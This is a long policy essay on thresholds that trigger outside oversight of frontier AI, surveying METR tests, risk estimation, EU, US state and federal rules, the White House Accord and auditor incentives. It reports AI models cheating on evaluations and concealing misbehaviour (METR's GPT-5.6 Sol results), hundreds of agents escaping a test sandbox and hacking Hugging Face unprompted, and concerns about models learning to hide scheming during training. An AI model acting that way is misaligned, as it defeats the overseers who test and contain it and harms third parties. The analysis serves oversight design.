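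Testers can also run out of difficult tasks. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, METR used more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day. Once a model succeeds at most of the longest tasks, METR must estimate its horizon from very few failures.

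In June 2026, METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before its release and obtained three incompatible results. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested in the same setup. In one task, for example, it extracted hidden source code that showed the expected answer. METR normally counts cheating as failure, but it also calculated results under other rules.

| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
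|---|---|---|
| As failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range that the tasks can reliably measure |

None of these treatments is clearly right. A model that cheats might also have been able to solve the task honestly, so counting cheating as failure could understate its ability. Counting it as success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. Discarding the attempts left METR without data on several of the most informative long tasks, and the resulting interval extends to more than five years of full-time work. For the earlier GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR had estimated 2 hours 42 minutes, with a range of 1 hour 15 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes.

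Suppose a law required an outside audit at 40 hours, a figure invented for this example. GPT-5.6 Sol would be well below the threshold under METR's usual method and above it under the other two. The developer and the regulator would then argue about how to score cheating, each knowing which method favored its position.

METR considered none of the three figures robust. It still concluded that the model could not fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this on the long-term trend and on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied. The conclusion seems reasonable, but it depended on evidence from the company being examined. METR warned readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

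A threshold can work without an exact measurement if officials act on serious doubt. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra, a model it had not yet released, had reached the Critical cyber level. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). On September 1, after more tests, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* reported that the model did meet the threshold. Waiting for certainty would have delayed the response by more than three weeks. Acting on doubt will sometimes restrict a harmless model, so the rule needs a way to lift precautions when better evidence shows they are unnecessary.

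### Estimated risk

Other industries state limits on risk directly. Koessler and colleagues describe the limits in the British nuclear industry, where a risk of death to a member of the public above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable and one below 1 in a million is broadly acceptable. Engineers can estimate the failure rates of pumps and valves from long experience. AI developers have no comparable record of AI-assisted pandemics, and the risk of one depends on what malicious people choose to do.

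Small disagreements about each step also compound. Suppose analysts think that between 1 and 10 people a year will seriously try to cause a biological catastrophe with an AI model's help. They estimate a 1% to 10% chance that the model gives a given person the missing expertise, and a 1% to 10% chance that the attack then succeeds. Multiplying the low figures gives 1 in 10,000 per year, and multiplying the high ones gives 1 in 10. A limit of 1 in 1,000 would fall inside that range, so analysts couldn't use the estimate to settle whether to release the model.

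Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) expect estimates for rare and novel catastrophes to be very broad ranges like this. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* recommends setting thresholds with a margin of safety and comparing the danger with a suitable baseline, such as what people could do without the model. It calls for "good, not perfect" thresholds because reliable estimates might not be available until after a catastrophe.

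Researchers have begun to estimate how much AI could increase the risk of catastrophe. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 forecasters with strong records. The median expert put the annual risk of a human-caused epidemic killing more than 100,000 people at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI models could match a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting, but only to 0.4% if the models also had safeguards and screening of synthetic DNA orders was compulsory. Since each such epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people, the increase from 0.3% to 1.5% amounts to at least 1,200 expected deaths a year.

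The survey links a measurable capability to a level of risk and shows how much the safeguards might help, which is what a regulator needs to set a capability threshold. But the experts typically expected AI models to reach that capability level only after 2030, while tests run alongside the survey suggested that OpenAI's o3 had already reached it. Experts who misjudged AI's progress by that much may also have misjudged its consequences.

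In December 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, tried a more detailed method for estimating cyberattack risk. It built nine risk models that break attacks into steps. Experts, and AI models simulating experts, estimated how an AI system's score on a benchmark would change the number of attackers, their chances of success and the damage. SaferAI then combined the estimates by simulation. The method makes its assumptions visible, so critics can dispute one step without rejecting the whole result, but it doesn't show that the assumptions are right.

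### The size of the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan propose regulating large developers, which avoids the need to decide what counts as one model. A developer may train dozens of variants, distill one into another and use some only for internal research. Its security and the way it supervises its own AI agents affect all of them. If the rule were based on the company's spending on AI research, for instance, the duties would begin before any particular model existed and would still apply if a model fell just short of a compute threshold. Companies already record spending in their accounts, though the regulator would have to define which costs count.

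Anthropic's policy is partly similar. It suggests that third parties should determine which developers must provide risk analyses, and that one analysis could cover a broad category of models. It is also meant to spare smaller developers unnecessary work.

The main objection is that danger doesn't always increase with size. DeepSeek put the cost of turning its base model into R1 at $294,000, on top of about $6 million for training the base model. These figures exclude staff, earlier experiments and buying processors, so DeepSeek spent much more in total. But a company that distills or modifies another developer's published model could avoid many of those costs too, and the model it produced on a small budget could still help people make biological weapons.

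A size rule also doesn't measure how dangerous a large developer's current work is. The rule could require permanent inspection of large developers, with capability tests used to decide when stricter measures apply. Small developers would need a separate trigger, perhaps an official's power to designate a model on evidence of a dangerous capability. That power would be discretionary, and it would work only if someone outside the company had found the evidence.

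### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of several models, with reduced safeguards, in an environment meant to be cut off from the internet. The models escaped the controls and compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and of Hugging Face's, according to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). The model mainly responsible was an internal research model comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol.

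METR counted about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, which nobody had told them to carry out. According to METR, they seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation's scoring worked. No customer was using the model, so a rule that required a check only before release would not have applied.

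The behavior that led to the breach had emerged in OpenAI's research environment more than two months earlier, according to the cybersecurity news site CyberScoop (2026). Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments.

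METR had published its GPT-5.6 Sol results on June 26, about two weeks before the attack. It knew from incidents OpenAI had shared that the model sometimes cheated and concealed misbehavior. METR took OpenAI's detection of these incidents as a sign that the company would notice more serious misalignment. The later breach makes this less reassuring, although OpenAI's internal monitoring had found real problems. METR had also warned that a conventional test before release could not show whether models were learning to evade monitoring, which would require deep access to internal systems.

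Inspecting the safeguards that OpenAI uses for customers might not have revealed the problem either. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* concludes that guardrails the company uses in production would have flagged the activity as unsafe. An inspector examining the product before release could therefore have approved safeguards that worked well, even though the research environment lacked them.

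The incident also shows the limits of using an accident as a trigger. No rule like aviation's put an independent authority in charge of the investigation. OpenAI brought in the security company CrowdStrike and asked two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, to examine the models' behavior. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI limited METR and Redwood's analysis to July 7–13. That week included many of the key events but not the period in May when the behavior emerged. An investigator with legal authority could have chosen which dates to examine.

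A useful incident rule would therefore cover near misses, such as an agent leaving its test environment without doing damage. Developers would have to report these to someone outside the company, much as airlines report serious incidents as well as crashes. If every blocked attempt counted, investigators would receive thousands of reports, so the rule might begin with cases where a model got past a security boundary.

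### When the check should happen

An outside check can come at several points, and the evidence available at each is different.

| Moment | What an outsider could examine | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Planned compute, security, earlier models, plans for testing | There is no new model to test |
| During training | Unfinished versions of the model, training data, the developer's response to problems | The outsider needs access to trade secrets |
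| Before internal use | Access to tools and networks, monitoring, first capability results | The developer may already have run dangerous tests |
| Before release | The final model and its safeguards | Harm may already have occurred inside the company |
| After release | Misuse, new tools, better ways of using the model | Members of the public are already exposed |

Apollo Research's *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues for checks during training. Apollo, which tests AI models for deception, is most concerned about "scheming", in which a model covertly pursues its own goals while hiding its intentions or abilities. A model might show this tendency halfway through training and learn to hide it by the end. Developers could also remove the visible signs unintentionally, since repeatedly retraining a model whenever its written reasoning looks alarming may make the reasoning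 look reassuring without making the model safer.

Apollo proposes testing unfinished versions of the model, called checkpoints, first. Initially, the developer could run an outsider's tests itself and return the results. With greater access, outsiders would inspect the training data and the tasks the model is rewarded for completing. They could also review a log of what the developer noticed during training and how it responded. Much of this could happen while training continued, so it would not delay release the way a final test does.

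Apollo admits that nobody yet knows how best to detect scheming during training. It also plans to carry out such assessments, so it would benefit if they became standard, but its argument about hidden behavior doesn't depend on that. Developers could try the simplest version with few resources. Checking earlier would not help, though, if a model learned to hide its goals before any test could detect them.

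Company policies already partly cover the period before release. OpenAI's 2025 framework covers agents used only internally if they substantially advance the frontier, and it allows for testing an unfinished model that might pose a severe risk. Anthropic promises to publish an analysis within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than those it has already analyzed. The model could run for a month before that analysis appears. When Anthropic commissions an external review, the chief executive approves the risk report before the board sees it. The reviewer receives it within a week of the board, an arrangement that can expose a bad decision but isn't designed to prevent one.

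Since the breach, OpenAI has required a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before release. It now trains frontier models without live internet access and monitors all internal uses that involve tools, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also has strong models try to break out of the research system so that staff can find weaknesses. These substantial changes put more of the checking where the July incident began. But both review bodies that OpenAI names, a safety advisory group and a board committee, are internal.

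Evaluators often need to weaken a model's safeguards to discover what it can do, as was the case with the agents in July. An outsider should therefore approve the containment before anyone runs a dangerous test, just as regulators and ethics boards review a trial plan before a volunteer takes a new drug. Applying the 30-day wait to every version of a model would be impractical because one training run produces many. The outsider could instead inspect the test environment, approve it for a stated range of capabilities and inspect it again when models exceed that range. Because this check concerns a laboratory rather than a finished model, the developer's size or planned compute would be a better trigger than a capability that nobody has yet tested.

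Capability testing would then continue through the model's life. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes an approach in which evaluators test again when a model surpasses the previous best, when the developer adds tools such as web search, or when outside researchers find better ways to use it. Each round takes money and staff time, and experienced evaluators are scarce. The Frontier Model Forum says that outside assessment is particularly valuable when a model is near or has reached a capability threshold. Giving priority to those models is a sensible way to ration evaluators, but it relies on someone, at present usually the developer, noticing that a model is getting close.

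## Which AI laws and proposals already tie outside oversight to a threshold?

Most AI laws now in force require large developers to publish information about their safety work, but don't require anyone outside the company to check it. Illinois is the main American exception, but its audits won't begin until 2028. The European Commission can make a developer withdraw a dangerous model, and Chinese regulators can keep a chatbot from launching. None of the American state laws lets an auditor or evaluator block a release.

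| Regime | Trigger threshold | What it triggers | Who checks | Can the checker stop a release? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations, or designation by the Commission | Testing, risk reduction, incident reports | The developer, outside evaluators under a voluntary code, the Commission | Not beforehand, but the Commission can restrict or withdraw a model | In force, with fines possible since August |
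| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ operations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Published framework, incident reports | No outside check required | No | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | Same as California | Similar duties, plus registration | No outside check required | No | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ operations and $500 million in revenue | Annual audit | An auditor the developer hires | No | Enacted, with audits from 2028 |
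| US executive order, June 2026 | None made public | Testing before release | Federal government | Not officially, but the government has held models back | Signed |
| White House Accord | None | Internal controls and an outside audit | An auditor or evaluator the company chooses | No | Signed, not binding |
| FINRA-style body | Not settled | Up to 30 days of testing before release | An industry-funded body | Not at first | Proposal |
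| FRONTIER Act | 10²⁶ operations, then revenue and spending | Audits and licensed verification | Auditors, verifiers, Commerce Department | The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model | Not passed |
| South Korea | 10²⁶ operations and other criteria | Risk assessment, report to a ministry | The developer | No | In force, with fines deferred |
| United Kingdom | None | Voluntary testing | AISI | No | No statute |
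| China | Public service that could influence opinion | Security assessment and registration | Regulators | Yes | In force |

### The European Union

Under the AI Act, a developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model crossing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. A panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission to a dangerous model below the threshold. Under the Commission's guidelines, computation used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the threshold. For a model distilled from DeepSeek's R1, this would include the computation used to generate the training examples but not the much larger amount used to train R1.

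Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a model with systemic risk must evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The act lets the developer do the evaluation itself, but the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, calls for outside evaluation. Developers can sign the code to show that they are complying with the act.

Signatories agree to have qualified, independent evaluators test the model as well, with two exceptions. A developer may skip outside testing if the new model is at least about as safe as a comparable one that has already been through the process. The developer may also skip it after searching early for a qualified evaluator, for example through a public call lasting 20 business days, and failing to appoint one. In that case, the developer must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk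 is acceptable.

Both exceptions have practical reasons. Retesting every minor update would waste scarce evaluators' time, and a law can require more reviewers than exist, as the EU's medical device rules did. But the developer is the first to judge whether its new model is as safe as the old one and whether a candidate evaluator is qualified, so a company that wanted to avoid outside testing would probably try these exceptions first.

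Most of the leading Western developers signed the Code. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, which includes the rule on outside evaluators, and Meta refused to sign. Meta must still obey the act, but it can try to show compliance by other means.

The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents and access to a model, including its source code, and can evaluate the model or appoint independent experts to do so. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the developer to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is greater, so a developer with $20 billion in revenue could owe up to $600 million.

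These powers are stronger than those in any American AI statute, but the Commission doesn't approve models before release. Signatories send it a report on each model by about the time the model is released, so officials may not start reading it until the public has access. Early enforcement has also been lenient. The Commission said it would treat signatories that hadn't fully implemented the Code in its first year as acting in good faith. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

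### What the American states require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026 and covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must all publish a report when they release a new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework, follow it, and regularly send the state a summary of the risks from internal use. The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation.

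Large developers have to describe how they use third parties to assess risks, but the law sets no minimum for that use. An earlier draft would have required annual independent audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the bill passed.

*Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report (Ziosi et al., 2026), describes the law as trusting companies to design their own precautions while giving public bodies the means to verify what they claim. It presents the law partly as a way to gather evidence for later policy, since acting too early could entrench bad rules and acting too late could leave people exposed. I think "verify" overstates what the state can do so far. Officials receive documents the companies write, and the law gives them no inspectors or auditor's findings to check those documents against. The report says California will need to strengthen its evaluation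 capacity.

In February 2026 a watchdog group claimed that OpenAI had violated California's AI safety law with its GPT-5.3-Codex model, and OpenAI denied the claim (Fortune, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, 2026). The law doesn't require audits, so resolving such a dispute depends on whether the attorney general decides to investigate.

SB 53 also defines incidents narrowly. Losing control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or bodily injury. A separate clause covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. If an agent broke out of a test environment and hacked another company without hurting anyone, neither clause might apply. The law therefore does not clearly require developers to report the kind of near miss that an aviation authority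 would expect to hear about.

New York's RAISE Act uses the same compute and revenue thresholds. Developers must report incidents within 72 hours and register with an office inside the state's financial regulator. The version legislators passed in June 2025 also banned releasing models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated amendments that dropped this ban and brought the law closer to California's.

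Illinois's SB 315 adds an annual independent audit to similar disclosure duties. The auditor can report that a developer broke its own framework but can't veto anything, and a developer could train and release a model between two audits. The audit may still matter beyond Illinois, because a company is likely to use one framework nationwide. The Illinois auditor would then be checking the same document the company publishes for California and New York.

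Two California bills concern who should check AI systems. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have let the attorney general designate private organisations to certify them. Certified developers would have gained a defense against some lawsuits over injuries and property damage. Certification would have been voluntary rather than triggered by a threshold, so the most careless developers could have opted out. AB 1405 would have made AI auditors register with a state agency and let the public report auditors' misconduct, but it would not have required any developer to hire an auditor.

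The Trump administration has tried to limit these state laws. A December 2025 executive order created a Justice Department task force to challenge them in court. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to HB 286, a bill with the same 10²⁶ threshold. The bill would have required published safety plans and incident reports but no audit. A House committee had approved it without dissent, but it then died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

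### California's suit against OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. In his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI knew its models could act destructively and deceptively, but deliberately removed their safeguards for testing and put them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. He also alleges that the company broke its own internal policies while assuring the public that it tested models under strict control.

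According to the complaint, OpenAI ignored or missed signs of escape in the weeks before the attack, and the company says it learned of the attack only when Hugging Face told it, days later. OpenAI recently admitted to Bonta's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Bonta complains that the company answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

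These are one side's allegations. OpenAI's spokesman replied that the suit appears to single the company out over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and to its stronger safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The figure of 80 is hard to interpret without knowing what OpenAI counted, since it could include brief escapes that did no damage.

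The complaint cites California's public nuisance statute and its Unfair Competition Law, which long predate frontier AI and have no compute or revenue threshold. Bonta wants a judge to order changes to OpenAI's practices and make it give up any profits from those practices. If he wins, the court could impose conditions on how OpenAI tests its models, whereas SB 53 provides only for fines. But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for inspection. Bonta sued four months after the attack, and by his account the state still lacks a full list of incidents, which a broader reporting rule would have given it.

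### A voluntary test that held up releases

The federal government has intervened in releases without setting a threshold that triggers intervention. In May 2026 The New York Times reported that the Trump administration was considering a government review of new models before release, which might not block a model even if the results were bad. Hatheway (2026) objected in *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* that a review without consequences isn't meaningful oversight. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing office, already had voluntary agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, and announced new ones with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI the same week.

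In June, Trump signed an order creating a classified testing program that was officially voluntary. Later that month, the administration revoked public access to Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's newest frontier model, because of security fears. OpenAI also appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a small group of American companies at the government's request. This account comes from Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, by Dean Ball, who co-wrote the proposal to regulate large developers as entities.

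Ball argues that the order created a licensing system in practice, and that nobody, including the administration, knows how to qualify for a license. Without a safety standard, he expects officials to keep refusing requests to release models as capable as Anthropic's Mythos. He also doubts the government could write a good standard soon. He says officials fired a new head of CAISI within days of hiring him, and other staff were reportedly under a stop-work order for much of the crisis.

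Ball works for OpenAI, which the restrictions affected, though he stresses that he is not speaking for it. He is also a former White House adviser and accepts that the administration's security concerns are legitimate. A company may legally refuse a request but not a licensing requirement, though this matters little if the government can cut off public access to a model anyway. I think "licensing in practice" fairly describes what happened in June, except that a normal licensing system tells applicants what they must show.

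The restrictions did not permanently ban new models, and Anthropic released a successor, Claude Fable 5.1, on September 1. But the episode gave developers a reason to want formal rules, even ones that constrain them. Ball compares them to cryptocurrency companies, which came to prefer clear regulation after the Biden administration acted against them without clear rules.

On July 14, Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body modeled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees American stockbrokers. The industry funds FINRA, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. Under the proposal, developers would submit frontier models up to 30 days before release for tests of dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities. Participation would be voluntary at first and later required to operate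 in the United States. On July 17, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a similar plan, developed with the involvement of Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent.

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* calls the FINRA model a reasonable starting point but lists several unresolved problems. Developers would pay for their own examination, much as bond issuers paid the agencies that rated their bonds before the 2008 financial crisis. A body with early access to every frontier model would also be a prime target for spies, whereas no FINRA inspection has ever produced a national security secret. The Council recommends that AI companies' money not be used to define what counts as safe, though it could pay for shared testing equipment.

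### The FRONTIER Act

The most detailed federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced on July 23. It grew out of a June discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) explains that CAISI would have licensed the verifiers under that draft. The bill instead assigns licensing to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security.

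The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, divides developers of models above 10²⁶ operations into three tiers. Each tier also has the duties of the tier listed above it in this table.

| Tier | Revenue and AI spending over the previous 36 months | Added duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | No minimum | A public report on each new model, incident reports within 72 hours |
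| Large | More than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending | A public framework, annual outside audit, registration, regular reports on risks from internal use |
| Very large | More than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending | Continuing assessment by a licensed verifier, with a report at least every six months |

Rep. Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, says this confines the burden to "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). A developer must meet both the revenue and the spending test to reach a higher tier, so a laboratory that spent $20 billion on a frontier model and sold nothing would stay in the lowest tier, with no audit, however dangerous the model was. Requiring developers to meet only one test would fix this,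 although it would also bring in big companies that spend little on AI.

The bill also lets the under secretary raise the thresholds but not lower them. The under secretary must review them at least every two years, taking improvements in algorithms into account. But if those improvements let developers build the same capabilities with a tenth of the compute, Congress would have to pass another law to lower the compute threshold.

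The verifier must judge whether a developer's framework and safeguards are good enough, meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring $50 billion in benefits but has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion catastrophe. On a simple calculation the expected loss is

0.01 × $1 trillion = $10 billion

so the model would pass. With benefits of only $5 billion, it would fail. The standard thus allows a more useful model to be more dangerous, whereas the aviation rules set the same limit for a popular airplane as for an unpopular one. It also requires verifiers to estimate benefits as well as risks, when even the risks are very hard to estimate.

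Verifiers get access to staff, systems and unredacted records, and they send their reports to the government and the developer at the same time. The developer then has 14 days to explain what it will do about any recommended corrections. The verifier has up to seven more days to give its opinion on whether the developer's response is enough. The bill provides fines of up to $1 million per violation per day for refusing access or failing to respond. It doesn't clearly provide a fine for rejecting a verifier's advice, though the under secretary could write regulations that make some corrections mandatory.

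A verifier could lose its license if models it had assessed turned out to be inadequately protected, unless it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored it. But it would be immune from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe, because an injured person would have to prove willful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. Immunity might attract more verifiers to a small market, but it would also weaken one incentive to be careful.

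A verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the secretary of commerce, who could suspend a model's development, release or internal use. Verifiers could not stop a release themselves. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final order 90 days. The secretary could renew a final order only after making a fresh finding. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office says that the developer could demand a hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and then go to court. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day.

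This would be the only way for the federal government to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would create a power to stop a release, but it would rule out informal restrictions on those grounds, like the ones in June. The threshold is high, because a catastrophic risk must involve more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. Nothing known about the Hugging Face attack suggests damage on that scale.

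The bill's reporting rules would have been more relevant in July. Unlike SB 53, the bill treats any loss of control of a frontier model as a critical safety incident, even if nobody is hurt. It doesn't define "loss of control", so developers could disagree with the government over whether a brief escape counts.

The House referred the bill to two committees on the day it was introduced, and by September it had gone no further, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). If it doesn't pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

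They would do so in a Congress controlled by Democrats, who won both chambers in November with at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. On November 19 Trahan outlined a rewrite of the most disputed clause. The July version would have stopped states from imposing new transparency, auditing and incident-reporting duties on developers, and its sponsors named the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets. Trahan's revision would leave any stricter state law in place, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). She had not released the full text by the end of November.

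The change removes much of what the technology industry hoped to gain from a federal law. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, reports on a debate in which Matt Schruers, who heads the trade group CCIA, called for a single national standard because conflicting state rules are especially costly for small businesses. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. A strict federal law that most states would have no reason to exceed is compatible with both positions, but industry would like that version least.

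A Senate majority of 56 is short of the 60 votes that most bills need, and Trump could veto anything that passed. It is also unclear how Democrats will organise their work on AI. Some incoming committee leaders oppose a special AI panel because it would take over part of their responsibilities, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

### The White House Accord

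On September 29, 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It commits companies to four layers of control.

1. The company monitors its models' capabilities and behavior during training and use, looking especially at cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and unintended hacking.
2. An internal team determines whether those controls work and whether staff are fixing the problems it finds.
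3. An external auditor or evaluator does the same from outside.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives both sets of reports and makes sure that the company deals with the problems.

Only the third layer is independent oversight, because the internal team and the board are both part of the company. The first layer, however, covers training, which many release-based rules do not.

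The Accord has no legal force, sets no penalties and puts no agency in charge, though Trump called it "morally binding". The National Law Review points out that it also doesn't define an independent auditor, specify what the auditor must test, or require anyone to publish the results. A company could choose a friendly auditor, receive a critical report and share it only with its board without breaking any of the commitments. The Accord also has no trigger threshold. Its commitments cover "frontier" models without defining them, so a signatory can decide which of its models qualify.

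The Accord is still some evidence of what the companies will accept. Its signatories agreed that eventually "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations." This would make it awkward for them to argue that outside audits are unworkable, although they could still dispute who appoints the auditor and what happens after a bad report.

### South Korea, Britain and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, applies safety duties to models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations that also meet criteria for advanced technology and wide effects on people's lives or rights. Developers must assess and reduce the risks and report the results to the science ministry, but the act doesn't require an outside evaluator. The maximum fine is 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A fine that small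 has little effect by itself on a company spending billions on a model.

Britain has no threshold that triggers outside oversight of frontier AI. Its well-regarded AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models before release with developers' agreement. The Labour government came to power in 2024 promising binding rules for the companies building the most powerful models, but it has not passed any. AISI can therefore tell a developer about a dangerous capability it finds, but it can't require access to the next model or delay the release of the current one.

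China requires checks before release, but the trigger is a service's capacity to influence opinion or mobilise people, not compute. Since 2023, a company that offers such a generative AI service to the public has had to complete a security assessment and register with the authorities, who can hold up the launch. The accompanying national standard requires the developer to keep a bank of at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. Testers draw at least 300 of them at random, and the model must refuse at least 95% of that sample.

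Many of those questions concern political content rather than weapons or cyberattacks, so a model could pass and still pose the dangers that Western safety frameworks try to address. The rules also exempt models that a company develops and uses without offering them to the public. A Chinese developer would not need approval to run a swarm of hacking agents in its own laboratory, because the trigger is the size of the audience that a model might influence.

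## Can an evaluator be independent when the company controls pay and access?

Large AI developers in Illinois will hire and pay their own auditors, and the White House Accord also lets companies choose who examines them. The best evidence on how these arrangements affect auditors' honesty comes from polluting factories in western India.

### Factories and garages

The state of Gujarat requires many industrial plants to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. Each plant traditionally chose its auditor and negotiated the fee. With the regulator's help, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran a two-year experiment on 473 plants, which they reported in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They moved a random half of the plants to a new system:

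1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random.
2. A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee.
3. Engineers returned to a random sample of the plants and repeated the auditor's measurements.
4. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particulate matter, which is mostly soot and dust. Repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to falsely report that a reading met the standard. The plants responded by cutting their emissions by an average of about 0.2 standard deviations, or a fifth of the typical variation among plants, and most of the reduction came from the worst polluters.

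Auditing firms that worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the main problem was the auditors' incentives rather than a lack of skill. The experiment can't show how much each change contributed, because the researchers introduced them together.

*Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013), by Victor Bennett, Lamar Pierce, Jason Snyder and Michael Toffel, studied a similar problem using about 28 million vehicle emissions tests at more than 11,000 garages in New York State. Garages with more competitors nearby passed cars considerably more often, and they were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Competitors weren't assigned at random, so other differences between neighborhoods could explain part of the pattern, but it would fit with drivers shopping around for a lenient test.

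A simple calculation shows why. Leniency pays an auditor when

*q* × *V* > *c* × *L*

where *q* is the probability that a critical report costs the auditor the client, *V* is the value of the client's future business, *c* is the probability that someone exposes a false report, and *L* is what exposure would cost. Suppose that the future business is worth $4 million and a critical report has a 50% chance of losing it. The expected cost of honesty is $2 million. If exposure would cost $10 million but has only a 5% chance of happening, the expected cost of leniency is $500,000. The figures are invented, but they show what the Gujarat reforms did. Random assignment brought *q* close to zero, and the repeat measurements raised *c*. More competition among auditors does the opposite if the client still chooses, because it raises *q*.

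### When access is the payment

Unlike those garages, many AI evaluators don't live on fees from the companies they examine. Most are nonprofits, according to Formosa Deportiva's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). In August, METR (2026) said it had raised around $71 million in commitments in six months. An evaluator with that much money can afford to lose a client, but it can't study an unreleased model without the developer's permission. For such an evaluator, *V* in the calculation above stands for future access instead of future fees.

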